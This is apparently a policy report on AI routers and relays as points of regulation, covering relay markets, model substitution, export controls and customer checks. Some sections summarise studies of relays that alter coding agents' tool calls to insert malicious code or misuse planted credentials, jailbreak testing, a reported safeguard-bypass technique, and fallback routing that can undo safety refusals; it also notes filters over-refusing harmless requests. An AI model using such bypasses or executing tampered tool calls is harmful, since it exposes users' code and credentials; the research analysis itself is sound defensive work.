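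OpenRouter could also include identity tests in the same traffic by sending Zhu and colleagues' prompts to every provider of an open-weight model and comparing the results with those from a copy on its own machines. Because honest providers differ so much, a single unusual result should lead only to questions. A provider whose answers change suddenly while other providers' stay the same would deserve more suspicion.

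OpenRouter is also checking network paths to find providers that forward requests to third parties. It can see the server it connects to, but usually not the machines behind it. Canary links can reveal some of these third parties, because the network from which someone opens a link may belong to a company that should never have received the prompt. These checks would be more useful if providers had to declare their subcontractors, since OpenRouter could then treat forwarding to any undeclared company as a breach of contract.

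Signed responses would help with the narrower problem of tampering by intermediaries. A provider could attach a digital signature covering the prompt, the answer, the model's name and the time, which the customer could then check. If Anthropic signed Claude's answers, a router could not pass off a cheaper model as Claude, and the check would fail if an intermediary had added hidden text to the prompt.

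For open-weight models, the signature would come from whichever company ran the model. DigitalOcean's signature would prove that DigitalOcean claimed to have run a DeepSeek model, which is useful in a dispute but isn't evidence that the claim is true. A signature also can't show whether anyone kept a copy of the data.

### Who could check the router

In all of these measures, the router checks other companies rather than itself. OpenRouter stated that the November findings did not show any breach of its own systems. That is weaker than evidence that no breach occurred, for the same reason that an untriggered canary doesn't prove a prompt is safe.

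Outside researchers could test a router by sending matched sets of canaries, half directly to a provider and half through the router. If only the secrets sent through the router leaked, the router or the route it chose would be suspect. Auditors can use a similar comparison to check whether a router delivers Claude, by comparing its answers with those from Anthropic's own service. They don't need a copy of the weights to do this.

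Customers who bring their own key (BYOK) can check more simply by comparing the provider's bill with the router's activity records. If the records show a request going to an expensive model, it should also appear on the bill. Model developers could make a similar comparison on a larger scale. For example, Anthropic can count the tokens it processes for OpenRouter's account. If OpenRouter's published totals for that endpoint were much higher, either the statistics would be wrong or some customers would be getting another model.

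None of these outsiders can establish whether the router stores prompts that it promises to discard. An auditor would need access to its code, storage and employee access logs. OpenRouter could hire a firm, but the firm would depend on OpenRouter for its fee. A government agency would be more independent, but would need either OpenRouter's consent or a legal power to inspect. An inspection would cover only the systems as they were that week, so the auditor would have to return unannounced, or OpenRouter would have to run its routing software on attested hardware between visits.

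## What users do when a router refuses them

A router's rules apply only to people who keep using it. Someone OpenRouter refuses can open an account with a model's developer, switch to another router, buy access from a relay (an unauthorised reseller), or run an open-weight model on rented or owned hardware. They can also give up. Whether the refusal prevents any harm depends on which they choose.

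### The alternatives

A user's options depend on who refused them. If a router's filter blocked a harmless question, the developer's own service may well answer it. If the developer has banned the user or doesn't sell in their country, authorised routers should block access to its models too, which leaves the user with relays or other developers' models.

| Alternative | Cost | Skill | Capability | Who can observe the use |
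|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct account with a developer | List price, without a router's fee | Very little | The best models on sale | The developer, which has the text and the payment details |
| Another router | About the same as before | Very little | Usually the same models | The new router and the inference provider |
| Relay | Often 70% or more below list price | Little | Uncertain | The relay's operator; the developer receives the text but can't tell who wrote it |
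| Open-weight model on rented hardware | Rent, even when the model is idle | Moderate | Behind the best closed models | The hardware company knows who pays, but normally doesn't inspect the text |
| Open-weight model on owned hardware | The price of the machine | Little for small models, more for large ones | Limited by the machine | Nobody else |

Price is a small obstacle to most misuse, because a few dozen answers would cost only a few cents at typical OpenRouter prices. It matters far more to programmers who run agents all day.

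Moving to a direct account with a model developer can make a misuser easier to identify. OpenRouter accepts customers who have only a cryptocurrency wallet, but Anthropic began asking some Claude users for a government photo ID and a live selfie in April 2026, according to Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. It covers only the operations Anthropic found, so it can't show how many went undetected.

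The easiest option for a refused user is to switch to another router, because a program usually needs only a new address and key. Under one reading of OpenAI's November rules, if one approved service bans a user from OpenAI's models, the others must do the same. No such arrangement covers open-weight models, which dozens of companies run.

Running a model at home is the only option that leaves no record with any company. The user can also pick a version that someone has altered so that it refuses nothing. The main drawback is that these models are less capable. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reports that even the leading Chinese open-weight models lag behind closed models such as Claude in third-party tests, and most people's computers can run only much smaller models.

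### Why relays have customers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exclude China from their markets. Academics and engineers in China told WIRED that they prefer Claude to Chinese models for writing code. A relay sells them access from a server abroad and takes payment through WeChat or Alipay, so they don't need a foreign credit card.

Relays are also much cheaper than the official services. Qian puts the usual discount at 70–90%. The cheapest relay that Lenhard (2026) tracks in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* had a median discount of 97.8%, and one package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $60.

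Relays can charge so little partly because they get access cheaply, through discounts, shared subscriptions and sometimes fraud. According to Qian, they can also make money by substituting cheaper models, overstating token counts and selling customers' prompts and answers.

Most customers seem to be ordinary users. Lawfare lists professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists alongside AI companies that train their models on Claude's answers. *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in the nonprofit MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, warns that ordinary users' traffic also helps conceal anyone who wants to hide what they are doing.

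The market is large, though nobody has measured its sales well. The network-security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relay servers in eight days of scanning and later more than 80,000 (Markovic, 2026, *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region*). The increase may partly reflect more scanning, and one business can run many servers. The first 10,867 were spread over 457 networks, none of which hosted more than about 11% of them, so no single hosting company could shut the market down.

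Team Cymru also found 17 relays that had sent about 81 gigabytes to Anthropic's service and received 1.4 gigabytes back. Markovic notes that the imbalance could fit large-scale automated querying, but the researchers couldn't read the text. Ordinary coding agents would produce a similar imbalance because they resend long histories. Someone copying Claude's abilities would mainly want its answers, so the small downloads are weak evidence of copying.

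Operating a relay can break Chinese law as well as the developers' terms. *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026), in the magazine 中国新闻周刊, reports that Shanghai police held one operator for 37 days over how he had obtained model access. In June, China's state security ministry warned that some relays resell customers' data to model developers and plant malicious code on customers' devices.

A relay's operator can copy the data because a relay, like any router, handles the full readable text, as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out. A coding agent's text can include a company's source code and passwords. It is less clear how many operators sell the data. Qian found Chinese developers who described the logs as the real source of profit, but could not verify that relays sell them systematically.

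A relay's operator can therefore still see a person who moves there, but has no duty to report a crime and has a financial reason to keep the customer.

### Whether relays deliver the model they sell

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether relays, which they call "shadow APIs", deliver what they advertise. They began with papers from two major AI conferences in 2024 and found 92 projects whose published code used commercial language models. Of these, 21 sent requests to a relay. The researchers then searched other published code for the same relay addresses, which led them to 17 relays used in 187 research papers. They excluded OpenRouter because it discloses where it sends requests.

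They tested only three of the 17 in depth, chosen for popularity, accessibility and the range of models they offered. They requested eight models from each, making 24 endpoints. In 11 of these (45.83%), the answers matched the behavioural fingerprint of a model other than the one requested. Answers from another three matched the requested model, but less closely than they should have.

The 11 failures are not equally suspicious. The results fall into three groups.

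| What the answers resembled | Endpoints | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A small open-weight model from another developer | 4 | GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B |
| An older or non-reasoning model from the same developer | 3 | DeepSeek-Reasoner resembled DeepSeek-Chat |
| A larger or newer model from the same developer | 4 | GPT-5 mini resembled GPT-5 |

A relay has good reason to replace GPT-5 with a small free model, but much less reason to give customers a better model than they paid for. Some of the last four failures may be fingerprinting errors. In a controlled test, the method wrongly flagged 3% of honest services. That rate would explain fewer than one of the 11 failures, but the test included only three honest endpoints.

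The GPT-5 result is also odd. At the two relays where GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, its score on a mathematics competition was only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official service's. A model as small as GLM-4-9B could hardly score that high, so the relays may have mixed several models, or the fingerprint match may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues treat a match as evidence of substitution, not proof.

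Accuracy differed most on a medical exam. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of the questions correctly through Google's own service but only about 37% through each relay, a gap of up to 47 percentage points. The gap on a legal test was 40 to 43 points. Yet the fingerprint matched the right model at all three relays. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the relays had switched off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. The relays' scores were nearly identical, so they may have a shared cause, perhaps a common supplier.

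Most results were less dramatic. One relay, for example, averaged only 2.6 points below the official services in accuracy on science and mathematics. Price did not predict quality, although 24 endpoints are too few to rule out a modest relationship.

The relays also changed how models responded to harmful requests. The researchers tried several jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards, and scored the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more harmful answers. Under one jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the relays. Under a different jailbreak, GPT-5 mini's score rose only slightly, from 0.02 through the official service to 0.04 through one relay.

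Relays therefore don't reliably weaken a model's safeguards, and someone who buys from one to get harmful help may get worse help than they expected. The bigger problem is for research, because a safety test run through a relay may measure a different model from the one the paper names. The findings come from late 2025, and Zhang and colleagues don't extend them to the 14 relays they didn't test. Four of the 17 relays have since closed.

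### Relays that attack their customers

In a second study, *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Santa Barbara looked for relays that harm their own customers. They bought access to 28 paid services from online shops and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They connected a coding agent to each service in an isolated environment and planted fake credentials for the service to find.

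| Behaviour | Paid services (28) | Free services (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Altered a tool call to insert malicious code | 1 | 8 |
| Used a planted Amazon cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Took cryptocurrency using a planted key | 0 | 1 |

An altered tool call is more dangerous than a wrong answer, because an agent may carry it out without asking anyone. The cryptocurrency loss was small. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a commentary based on the full paper, puts it at under $50, although 中国新闻周刊 reported $500,000.

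About 2% of the 428 services altered tool calls, and about 4% of the free ones used the Amazon credentials. The sample of paid services is too small to show that paying makes a customer safer. One of the 28 paid services was bad, so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.1% to 18%.

These counts are minimums. Two of the services altered tool calls only under particular conditions, so a short test could have missed others that did the same. Like Dragos's canaries, the planted credentials also can't reveal a service that quietly stores the text. But the sample came mainly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and it left out invitation-only services and those for large companies, so the results shouldn't be applied to OpenRouter or to an organisation's own gateway.

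Honest relays can expose their customers too. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured relays as decoys, and other operators began sending real customers' traffic through them. The decoys received 440 coding sessions containing 99 credentials. In 401 of those sessions, the agent could run commands without a person's approval. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* points out that a customer usually chooses only the first service in such a chain and can't see the rest.

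### Displacement

Displacement happens when someone refused in one place does the same thing elsewhere. Displacement doesn't make blocking pointless, but it makes the number of people a router blocks a poor measure of the harm prevented.

Suppose a router finds 100 people who are trying to misuse AI, each with a 10% chance of causing serious harm if nobody interferes. On average, they would cause 10 harmful incidents. If the router instead monitored them while letting them continue, and this allowed it or the police to stop 40% of them in time, the average would fall to six.

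Now suppose the router blocks all 100. Some stop, some move to a developer that monitors its users, and some move out of sight, to relays or their own hardware. The expected number of incidents is

incidents = 10% × [M × (1 − d) + H × c].

Here M is the number of people who move to the developer, d is the share of them that the developer stops in time, and H is the number who move out of sight. c measures how useful the hidden alternative is relative to the service they lost. It is 1 if the two are equally useful and lower if the alternative is weaker.

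If 40 people stop, 20 move to a developer that catches half of them, and 40 find an equally useful but unmonitored service, the result is 10% × (20 × 0.5 + 40 × 1), or five incidents. The table varies these assumptions but keeps d at 50%.

| Stop | Move to the developer | Move out of sight | Usefulness of the hidden alternative (c) | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 40 | 20 | 40 | 1 | 5.0 |
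| 10 | 20 | 70 | 1 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 20 | 70 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 70 | 1.3 | 10.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 1 | 10.0 |

Blocking is better than doing nothing in the first four rows. In the fifth row, it is slightly worse, which could happen if the refusal pushed people from a model that declined most of their requests to an altered one that declined none. In the last row, blocking prevents no harm and loses information, because everyone carries on where the router can't observe them.

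Blocking and monitoring are harder to compare. If 20 people move to the developer and the hidden alternative is equally useful, blocking leads to fewer incidents than monitoring when more than 30 of the 100 misusers give up. This threshold assumes that monitoring stops 40% of the misusers. If it stops only 10%, monitoring leaves nine incidents, and blocking leaves no more than nine even if nobody gives up.

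The lower figure seems closer to the present situation. OpenRouter normally stores no prompts and has a small staff, so it could investigate few suspects, and information prevents an attack only if someone acts on it. A router that kept serving someone it believed was planning an attack would also be taking a serious risk, since the attack might succeed before anyone intervened.

A router can refuse a dangerous request but leave the account open to observe what the person tries next, or it can close the account and pass the evidence to the police or the developer. After closing an account, the router cannot observe later requests from that account, but it can keep the evidence it already has, as OpenRouter may do with flagged child sexual abuse material.

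Nobody has published data on how real misusers divide among these groups. A router's operator could learn part of the answer by counting how many blocked people open new accounts, and developers could count how many arrive on their own services. Neither could distinguish people who move to relays or their own machines from people who stop.

### Whether friction is enough

Defenders of blocking argue that even if skilled people will find another service, each extra step discourages those with less skill or determination, who are probably the majority. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) cites research on digital piracy that supports this. Bans are unlikely to eliminate piracy, but they may make it troublesome enough to discourage casual users.

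How much harm blocking prevents depends on which misusers it stops. Suppose 90 of the 100 misusers are unskilled and each has a 1% chance of causing serious harm, while the other 10 are skilled and each has a 50% chance. On average, the unskilled group would cause 0.9 incidents and the skilled group would cause 5. If blocking stops 72 of the unskilled people and none of the skilled ones, the number of misusers falls by 72%, but the expected number of incidents falls by only about 12%.

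The case for friction is stronger if skilled people could do the same damage without AI, because a router can prevent only the harm that AI adds. AI may add the most harm by helping people who couldn't do the damage alone, and those are the people friction would deter.

The best available evidence on a real ban comes from Bao and colleagues, who studied whether researchers in countries where OpenAI barred ChatGPT, such as China and Russia, used it anyway. They had ChatGPT polish thousands of older abstracts and trained a classifier to recognise the changes in wording, such as more frequent use of "delve". They then ran the classifier on preprints, which are papers posted before formal publication.

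By August 2023, a classifier found signs of ChatGPT in about 12.6% of preprints, and use was 7.7% higher in countries with a ban on ChatGPT. More than 80% of the preprints from those countries came from China. The gap appeared before the first major Chinese chatbot opened to the public at the end of that month, so legal alternatives don't explain it.

Scientists who aren't native English speakers have more reason to use ChatGPT for editing, which could hide an effect of the ban. So the researchers compared Asian countries where English is not an official language, and use was still higher in those with a ban.

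The study is good evidence that the early ban didn't keep ChatGPT away from scientists, but weaker evidence about misuse. Scientists often have colleagues abroad, and a paper needs only one co-author with access. Polishing an abstract takes a single request, while a cyberattack may require weeks of steady access. Even the comparison within Asia can't show how much Chinese scientists would have used ChatGPT without a ban.

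Developers have since added stricter checks, but relays have made these easier for customers to get around because the operator handles the difficult parts. 中国新闻周刊 reports that relays advertise on short-video apps. One operator estimated that starting a relay costs 2,000 to 5,000 yuan (roughly $300 to $700). Qian writes that suppliers can replace a banned account within hours, and concludes that blocking raises the cost of access but rarely stops determined users.

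Payment data are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) surveyed 100 relays and found that 40 accepted cryptocurrency. Payments from wallets with suspected links to China rose above normal in the days after American developers released new models. Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, acknowledges that it can't confirm the reason from its data.

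Relays still have drawbacks for users. Okta's *free tokens for sale* warns buyers that they may lose access suddenly when a developer closes the underlying accounts. Losing access would disrupt a long project more than a single question. The risks of theft and of getting a weaker model should also deter some of the people who know about them.

This friction seems weakest where a ban affects many ordinary people. Chinese programmers who only want help with their code have created a market with advertising, customer support and price comparisons, which misusers can use too. A filter that refuses only a few clearly dangerous requests creates little demand for an alternative. But the hypothetical filter that wrongly refused 1.85 million requests a day would give many harmless customers a reason to look for a less strict service, where their traffic would make misusers harder to find.

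## Routers compared with computing power as a point of regulation

Governments have tried to control AI mainly through computing power, or compute. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, because training the most capable models takes thousands of them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is well suited to regulation because it is easy to detect, withhold and count, and because few companies supply it. The paper proposes that companies renting out compute protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers do, and cut off those who break the rules.

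Controls on compute do little to stop someone who wants a few dozen dangerous answers, because producing them takes almost no computing power. Routers handle requests this small. Heim and colleagues nevertheless leave out companies that sell access to ready-made models, adding only that the same four jobs could help a government that wanted to regulate these companies.

### The argument for regulating routers

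The case for treating routers as a chokepoint rests on five claims:

1. Much of the risky use of AI passes through a few routers.
2. Routers can identify the customers responsible.
3. Routers can stop the requests.
4. People whom a router refuses have only poor substitutes.
5. Someone has both the authority and the incentive to make routers act.

Strength in one claim can't make up for weakness in another, because their effects roughly multiply:

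share of misuse prevented = p × s × g.

The share of misuse that router regulation prevents is p × s × g, where p is the share of misuse that passes through regulated routers, s is the share of that misuse the routers stop, and g is the share of the people stopped who don't find a good substitute. Nobody has measured any of these, but if they were 20%, 50% and 40%, regulation would prevent 4% of misuse. A rule that bound developers as well as routers would cover more misuse and leave fewer substitutes. If it raised p to 80% and g to 70%, with s still at 50%, it would prevent 28%.

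The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman proposed a more general test in *Gatekeepers* (1986). A gatekeeper is a third party that can prevent wrongdoing by withholding its help, as an accountant does by refusing to approve false accounts. Kraakman argued that the law should rely on gatekeepers when four conditions hold: ordinary penalties fail to deter serious wrongdoers, gatekeepers lack enough reason of their own to act, they can reliably stop the wrongdoing even if wrongdoers look for help elsewhere in the market, and the law can make them do so at a reasonable cost.

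Penalties clearly fail to deter some people who misuse AI, such as hackers working for foreign governments. Routers' own incentives to act on misuse depend on the model. OpenRouter could lose access to OpenAI's models if it ignored misuse of them, but most developers of open-weight models can't withdraw access in this way, so a legal duty would add more for those models. The condition about alternatives is the hardest for routers to meet.

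Kraakman also distinguished "bouncers", who keep wrongdoers out, from "chaperones", who stay with them and step in when necessary. A bouncer mainly needs to know who the customer is, but a router acting as a chaperone needs to know what the customer is doing, which usually means reading prompts it doesn't normally keep.

### Testing the claims

OpenRouter is big enough to matter to a regulator, but it handles only a few percent of business spending on AI, and its share of misuse is unknown. In the best-documented cases, people misusing models went through developers' own services, relays or stolen accounts. The case for OpenRouter as a point of regulation is stronger for open-weight models. Its customers sent those models about 28 trillion tokens a day in late November, or about 60% of what Google's entire API had handled a month earlier. A regulator would also find it easier to deal with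 OpenRouter than with the 80 inference providers behind it.

Regulation could break up that concentration, because a rule that applied only to OpenRouter would mostly help its rivals. A chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars, whereas a new router needs only software and accounts with inference providers. Axios cites a report that Meta is building a competing router called Switchboard, and anyone can install LiteLLM for free.

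A law could require routers to identify their customers much better than they do now, but even a perfect check on an application's owner would give the router no information about the person using the application.

A router can enforce some rules better than others. It can reliably withdraw a named model, but a filter for dangerous questions would produce mostly false alarms if such questions are rare. Even so, a router has better information than a data centre. Heim and colleagues think compute companies could probably tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but could not check finer details without access to the customer's code and data.

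Customers refused by a router can instead use a direct account with a developer, a relay or their own hardware. If developers and routers refused the same people, these substitutes would be much less useful for getting the best closed models, although relay operators would still look for ways to get access. No rule for routers could take an open-weight model away from someone who has already downloaded it.

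### Routers, data centres and chips

| | Chips | Data centres | Routers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | A few companies design and make the most advanced ones | A few very large companies and many small ones | One large public marketplace, with rivals that can start cheaply |
| Ease of counting | Physical objects, though smugglers can hide them | Companies already bill by the chip-hour | Exact token counts, which say little about danger |
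| Exclusion | Only before the sale | At any time, for each customer | At any time, for each customer and model, but switching takes minutes |
| Reach over open-weight models | Can limit who trains and runs large ones | Can stop a training run, but can't recall released weights | Can remove a model for the router's own customers |

The difference in counting matters most. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that cloud companies investigate only customers whose total computing passes a threshold, such as the amount used to train GPT-4. The paper cites an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, so the threshold would have covered only a few models at the time. The threshold works because a powerful new model requires a huge amount of computing.

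Token counts don't separate dangerous customers from harmless ones. Someone planning an attack may spend only a few cents, while the heaviest users are mostly running coding agents. A regulator could instead single out customers by the model they use, but the most capable models also have many harmless users.

A data centre can exclude a customer more easily than a chipmaker can. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* that a cloud company supplies computing power only from moment to moment and can shut it off at any time. A government can't shut off a chip it has allowed someone to buy. A router can also cut off its customers at any time, but they have far less to move than a data centre customer halfway through training a model, who would have to find thousands of chips elsewhere.

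Routers can't replace compute controls, because nobody trains a large model by sending requests through a router. The closest case is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of doing this. If the accusations are right, access to a model can partly make up for a shortage of chips.

### What became of customer checks for cloud companies

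Egan and Heim modelled their proposal on the rules that require banks to know their customers. Under it, a cloud company would verify a large customer's identity and owners, ask what the computing was for, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government. They excluded the use of finished models from the scheme.

Their account of banking gives reasons for caution. American regulators didn't enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to many more reports, but also more evasion. Because banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, people split their money into smaller amounts. Someone could split computing work between cloud companies in the same way.

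Presidents of both parties supported identity checks on cloud customers. An order from Donald Trump's first term required the Commerce Department to propose them, and Joe Biden later added requirements about AI. The department's draft rule, published in January 2024, would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers (US Department of Commerce, 2024). The draft also covered foreign customers' training of large models that could help in cyberattacks, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

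The US Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected that good security practice would do more against abuse than identity checks. i2Coalition, a trade group for hosting and cloud companies, also objected, pointing out in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that most of its members were small or medium-sized. In *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, Allison and Triolo (2024) expected final rules by the end of 2024, but the Observatory still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025.

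The delay left a gap in the controls. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. This became known only because Reuters journalists read Chinese procurement documents. The problem was partly legal. Cloud companies had worked for nearly twenty years on the understanding that providing computing power was not an export, according to Crowell & Moring (2026).

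In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act. The law firm Baker McKenzie reads the House bill as giving the Commerce Department power over remote access to controlled items, including through software sold as a service. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think-tank brief, objects that the Senate version covers only rented infrastructure. A router's service is much closer to software than to rented infrastructure, so the House wording might cover it, but the Senate wording probably would not.

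A different kind of Commerce Department rule took effect on November 19. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the chip controls by using data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that advanced chips now need a licence if they are used in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or parents in China or certain other countries.

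This requirement applies to chips in data centres, so it could affect a router that owns none only indirectly. An inference provider that sells a lot of capacity to OpenRouter can't tell how much of it ends up with Chinese companies, and may start asking OpenRouter.

### What the law requires of routers

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties by role. A "provider" is a company that develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider of a model is usually its developer. A "deployer" uses an AI system in its own work, and a "distributor" passes on someone else's system.

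Of the roles in the Act, a marketplace router most resembles a distributor, but it doesn't fit the definition well. The Act defines distributors as suppliers of AI systems, whereas a router mostly sells access to bare models, which the Act treats separately. Distributors' main duties also apply only to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers are responsible for documenting general-purpose models and testing the riskiest ones. A router that resells models under their developers' names therefore seems to have few duties under the Act, though it could become a provider by selling a model under its own brand.

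Anonymous launches fit this scheme badly because a European customer can't tell which company is responsible for the duties. Requiring the router to give a regulator the developer's name on request would be an easy improvement.

American law requires routers to report child sexual abuse material, but not other dangerous uses of AI, such as questions about weapons or malware. California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents, but not companies that resell access to those models.

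Sanctions do apply to routers. An American router cannot legally sell to people on the Treasury's sanctions list, and embargoes bar most sales to countries such as Cuba and North Korea. The Treasury can fine a company even if it broke the rules unknowingly, which gives routers a reason to find out who is paying them.

For now, developers' contracts, such as OpenAI's conditions for approved services, demand more of American routers than AI legislation does.

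### The withdrawal of two Claude models

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export rules to take two closed models off the market. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Fable was the public version, and Mythos was the same model with some safeguards lifted. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), an order received on June 12 required the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone.

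An intermediary, Amazon, seems to have prompted the order. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm, relays a report that Amazon, which resells Claude through its cloud, had told the government about a technique for bypassing the safeguards. RANE says the technique gave access to Mythos, while Anthropic understood that it concerned Fable. Anthropic said the technique mostly consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it, and that other public models could do the same. It also said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

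Routers had very little influence on what happened next. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* announced that the company had suspended the model for all users to comply with the order. Netlify's *Claude Fable 5 now available in AI Gateway* (2026) warned customers on June 13 that requests would fail because Anthropic had suspended access. The programming platform GitLab discovered the shutdown through errors, and its incident record, *2026-06-13* (2026), describes users losing access before engineers removed Fable from the company's gateway.

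thinkBOLD's *Claude Fable 5 Status*, an outside monitor that tested Anthropic's API and OpenRouter every five minutes, listed the model as offline. OpenRouter's catalogue page for Fable, *Anthropic* (2026), still showed a price in mid-June, but Anthropic was no longer answering requests for it. Even if every router had ignored the order, their customers couldn't have used the model.

A future order could involve routers more directly. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order behind this suspension the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The law firm advised companies to check their routing logic, fallback settings and any outside platform that might still send requests to the two models.

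If Anthropic had kept Fable running only for Americans, routers would have had to check each user's nationality. OpenRouter couldn't have done that for the people using its customers' applications, so it would probably have dropped the model, and those applications' American users would have lost access to it through OpenRouter anyway.

The clearest case for giving a regulator some authority over routers is an order against an open-weight model. Such an order would be much harder to enforce than one against a closed model, because the developer couldn't recall the weights. The government would have to order each inference provider to stop serving the model, including providers abroad that might refuse. OpenRouter could stop sending its own customers' requests to the model at all of these providers at once. Determined users would still find it elsewhere, but many applications would probably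 switch to another model.

The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on June 30, in a letter quoted in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026). Vercel restored access to Fable the next day. In *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, Zheng (2026) warned that Fable's updated safety classifiers might refuse routine coding requests, and suggested listing other models for Vercel's router to try in order whenever Anthropic refused a request. TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway, advertises automatic fallback as a way to keep working when a government bans a model.

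Fallback helps honest customers, but it can undo a correct refusal by passing the same prompt to a model with weaker safeguards. Vercel's example uses other Claude models, so Anthropic's safeguards would still apply. A regulator could require routers to distinguish safety refusals from outages and to retry refused prompts only on models with comparable safeguards. This would need a standard label for refusals, and some harmless requests would go unanswered.

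Developers can also make a router withdraw a model without any government order. LLM Gateway's undated notice *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended* reports that the router stopped offering Fable while it worked through a usage-policy matter with Anthropic. The suspension covered requests through Amazon's cloud as well as Anthropic's own service.

### What payment networks show

Payment companies are among the most successful private gatekeepers on the internet. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Kirill Levchenko and colleagues traced the sale of drugs, counterfeit goods and software advertised through spam. Sellers had thousands of web addresses, but a handful of banks processed payments for 95% of the products in the study. The banks were a good chokepoint because a seller could replace a web address in minutes but needed much longer to replace a bank. A router is closer to a web address than to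 a bank in how easily it can be replaced, so it is a weaker chokepoint.

Payment companies have also used this power against lawful activity. In December 2010, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, though no court had ordered them to. In July 2025, the games shop itch.io hid adult games, many of them legal, from its search pages under pressure from its payment processors. The payment companies had no duty to hear from the people affected, and a merchant that loses card payments has few other ways to get paid.

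Stripe has agreed to buy OpenRouter, so one company would handle both payments and model access. OpenRouter cites Stripe's skill at managing fraud and abuse as one reason for the sale, and linking payment records to accounts could make banned customers easier to recognise. Stripe also processes payments for other AI companies, including OpenAI. If it shared its decisions across these services, a mistaken fraud flag could shut someone out of most of the market.

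Stripe also depends on the card networks, which could make demands of its subsidiary's customers, most obviously those offering adult roleplay. OpenRouter's promise of neutrality between models does not protect an application that Visa or Mastercard considers too risky. A law that makes routers responsible for safety should therefore limit what routers must refuse, because otherwise they may refuse anything that could cause trouble.

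### Identity checks for the most capable models

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, describes how cloud companies could check developers, or AI companies could check their users, the way banks check their customers. A router could check users of the models that pose the greatest risks. Customers would prove who they are and what business they run, and large applications would need a way to identify a user who caused serious harm.

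Checking customers can be expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial companies spent $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in the United States in 2022. A router would spend far less. If a document check cost $2, checking OpenRouter's 10 million customers would cost $20 million, about a seventh of its estimated annual revenue as of July. Checking only the tenth who wanted the most capable models would cost $2 million, plus the cost of staff to handle doubtful cases and appeals.

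Identity checks would deter some casual misusers and give the police a lead after an attack. They would do little to stop someone who can buy a verified account. Banks have a similar problem with shell companies, which hide their real owners. The US Treasury made companies report those owners from 2024, then exempted American companies a year later.

The checks would also exclude people without suitable documents and discourage those with good reasons for anonymity, such as dissidents. They seem worth imposing only for models whose developers already check their direct customers, since a router without matching checks would let people avoid the developer's. Extending them to every cheap open-weight model would cost much more and mainly push people toward running the models themselves.

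Security is a further objection, because a router already holds valuable keys and would now hold identity documents too. The compromise of LiteLLM in March 2026 shows how serious a breach can be. The gateway often runs alongside the keys for all of an organisation's AI providers. People download it about 97 million times a month, according to Comparitech's *LiteLLM supply chain attack compromises thousands*.

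On March 24, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Willison thinks they probably got the publishing password through an earlier attack on Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used. In *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, Schaumann (2026) warned a security mailing list that the code stole credentials and installed a backdoor. Trend Micro lists cloud credentials and server keys among the code's targets.

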